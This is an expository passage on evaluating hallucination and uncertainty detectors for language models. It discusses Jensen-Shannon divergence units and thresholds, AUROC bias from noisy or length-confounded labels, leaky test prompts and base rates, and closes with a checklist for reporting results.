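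Units are easier to convert, but only if a paper states them correctly. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured how much models changed their answers on topics such as euthanasia. They compared each answer distribution with a central one and averaged the results. They define their measure as a divergence between 0 and 1, and state that its maximum is about 0.46 with two options and 0.56 with three.

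These maxima do not match the definition and appear to be Jensen-Shannon distances, the square roots of the divergences, computed with natural logarithms, as SciPy does by default. For a complete change from "supports" to "opposes", the central distribution is (0.5, 0.5), and the JSD between it and either answer is 0.311 bits, or 0.216 nats. The square root of 0.216 is 0.46. For three options, the JSD is 0.318 nats and its square root is 0.56. A threshold of 0.4 would flag a complete reversal between two options if applied to the distance, but would miss it if applied to the divergence in bits, which is only 0.311.

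A rule that flags the highest 10% of individual values avoids the problem of units, because changing units doesn't change the ranking, but it flags 10% of answers even when the model makes no mistakes on a test. Differences in temperature, number of samples or hidden probability can also change the ranking. Even with the same formula, Li, Liu and colleagues needed thresholds from 0.50 to 0.85 for different model families. The safest course is to choose the threshold on labelled answers produced with the same models and settings that the detector will use.

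### When the label and the score share a bias

AUROC depends on labels of right and wrong, which a program usually assigns. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how mistakes in these labels affect the measured AUROC.

If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

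measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71. The distance between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every score, so the best score still ranks first if the test is large enough.

If labeling mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and the ranking of methods can change. Answer length is the main example. Many tests label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is the single word "1813", a correct six-word answer scores 0.29, which counts as a hallucination under a commonly used threshold of 0.3. Any uncertainty score that rises with length then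 appears to detect errors.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven labelling methods, on four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from matching words or comparing numerical representations of the text, but it came last when a language model judged whether the answer was right. Four people also labelled each of 450 randomly chosen answers, and the language-model labels matched theirs most closely.

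The sum, maximum and count of token JSDs also tend to rise with length, so they would probably look better than they are when evaluated against ROUGE-L F1 labels, though none of the eight scores was a JSD.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) measured how large the effect can be. Janiak and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets and labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table gives zero-shot AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Perplexity is one divided by the length-normalised likelihood.

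| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Of the three detectors, answer length performs best with ROUGE-L labels, and semantic entropy performs best with the judge's labels. The choice of labels also changes Mistral's measured accuracy, which is 7.8% with ROUGE-L and 39.0% with the judge.

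The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, is the fall in perplexity's AUROC divided by the lower value. Divided by the higher value, the fall is 31%. It is the largest fall among the six detectors in the paper's main comparison, though the AUROC of answer length alone fell by 47.2%, also relative to the lower value. Five example answers in the prompt made the models' answers more uniform and generally narrowed the gap. For Llama on NQ-Open, the AUROC of length-normalised entropy rose from 0.521 to 0.605 with the judge's labels, so bad labels can lower a detector's AUROC as well as raise it.

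None of the AUROCs in these tables is below 0.5, even for scores that perform close to chance. The researchers may have reversed any score that ranked the answers in the wrong order. If so, the AUROCs of weak scores are too high, because users of a detector have to decide in advance whether a high value is a warning.

Their comparison with human labels is less convincing than that of Santilli and colleagues. They say they chose the 200 answers because ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed on them, which exaggerates how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers. They also report a recall of 0.957 for both methods. That is impossible if the two always disagreed, because exactly one of them would then catch each wrong answer, and their recalls would add up to 1.

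Length is a source of error, but it also helps predict the judge's labels. With example answers in the prompt, the length of a single answer still had an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral under those labels. For Llama, the variation in length among ten answers reached 0.751, close to semantic entropy's 0.773. A JSD computed from ten answers per model should therefore be required to beat both of these baselines.

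If the same language model judges whether answers are correct and computes the uncertainty score, its errors can bias both. Santilli and colleagues warn against this, and it is easy to do by accident with JSD over meaning classes. In one example from Janiak and colleagues, a model answers that a topographic map shows "elevation", while the reference says "relief". A judge that misses the equivalence would label the answer wrong. If the same judge also groups the answers, it would put "elevation" and "relief" in different classes and raise the JSD. The score would then appear to detect an error, even though the answer was correct.

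Summaries are harder to label because they can fail in several ways. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 uncertainty scores against 31 quality measures covering relevance, consistency with the source, coherence and fluency. Only consistency concerns hallucination, so a score that predicts low ROUGE may be detecting a dull or incomplete summary rather than a hallucination. The paper found that the automatic measures did not always follow human ratings closely, but could still help identify the best uncertainty scores.

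### Test sets that give the answer away

A test can also fail because of the text it gives the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets in *PARALLAX*. Their prompts for four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, contained both a correct and a false answer. A simple comparison of word frequencies, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. They conclude that detectors with similar results may be picking up differences in wording.

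That baseline is weaker evidence than it looks. The printed formula compares the false answer in each pair with the reference answer, so both answers get the same value and the formula can't separate them. If the program instead compares each answer with the reference, it uses information that a detector doesn't have, which almost guarantees a high AUROC. Putting both answers in the prompt is still a serious flaw, because the model's internal values then reflect text that would never be present in real use. TriLens also compared between-layer JSD with entropy on four datasets, including HaluEval, so the way such experiments build their prompts matters.

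The other two datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on internal states reached AUROCs of about 0.91, while detectors that needed no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested them on only 100 answers, a fifth of the 500 they used. With about 31 answers in one class and 69 in the other, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06. These scores show that none of the detectors is strong on this dataset, but a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily have scored in the same range.

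### The share of wrong answers

AUROC does not depend directly on the share of answers that are wrong, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a JSD threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Wrong answers in the test | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 14% |

The AUROC could be identical in all three rows, so a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes a detector look far more practical than it would be for a model that is usually right. Balancing the test set also changes calibration error, as with Divergent Token Confidence.

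JSD can predict errors across combined datasets without predicting them within any one dataset. Suppose every question in an easy set has the same low JSD, and 10% of the answers are wrong. Every question in an equally large hard set has the same high JSD, and 50% of the answers are wrong. Within each set, JSD can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the combined set the AUROC is 0.74, because JSD is higher for the harder questions. Reporting the AUROC for each dataset separately reveals the difference.

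### What a report of a JSD result should state

Readers need the following details to check a JSD result or compare it with another:

- The distributions and outcomes: which models, prompts or layers the researchers compared, and whether an outcome is a token, a wording or a meaning class. For meaning classes, the report should also give the grouping method and its error rate.
- The formula: the weights, any rescaling, the base of the logarithm, and whether the value is a divergence or a distance. With more than two distributions, it should say whether the JSD is the generalised one or an average over pairs, which Gillis and Trappenberg treat as separate measures.
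- The estimate: the temperature, the number of answers per distribution, any correction for sampling error, and the JSD that random splits of the pooled answers produce. For token probabilities, the report should give the share that the interface hid and the mapping between vocabularies.
- The decision rule: how the researchers combined token values, and which labelled answers they used to choose the threshold.
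- The labels: who or what judged the answers, how often that judge agreed with people, and whether the same model also grouped the answers.
- The results: the numbers of right and wrong answers, and an AUROC with a confidence interval for each dataset. Length, likelihood and entropy should be tested on the same answers. If the detector is meant for use, the report should also give the share of flags that are correct at a realistic error rate.
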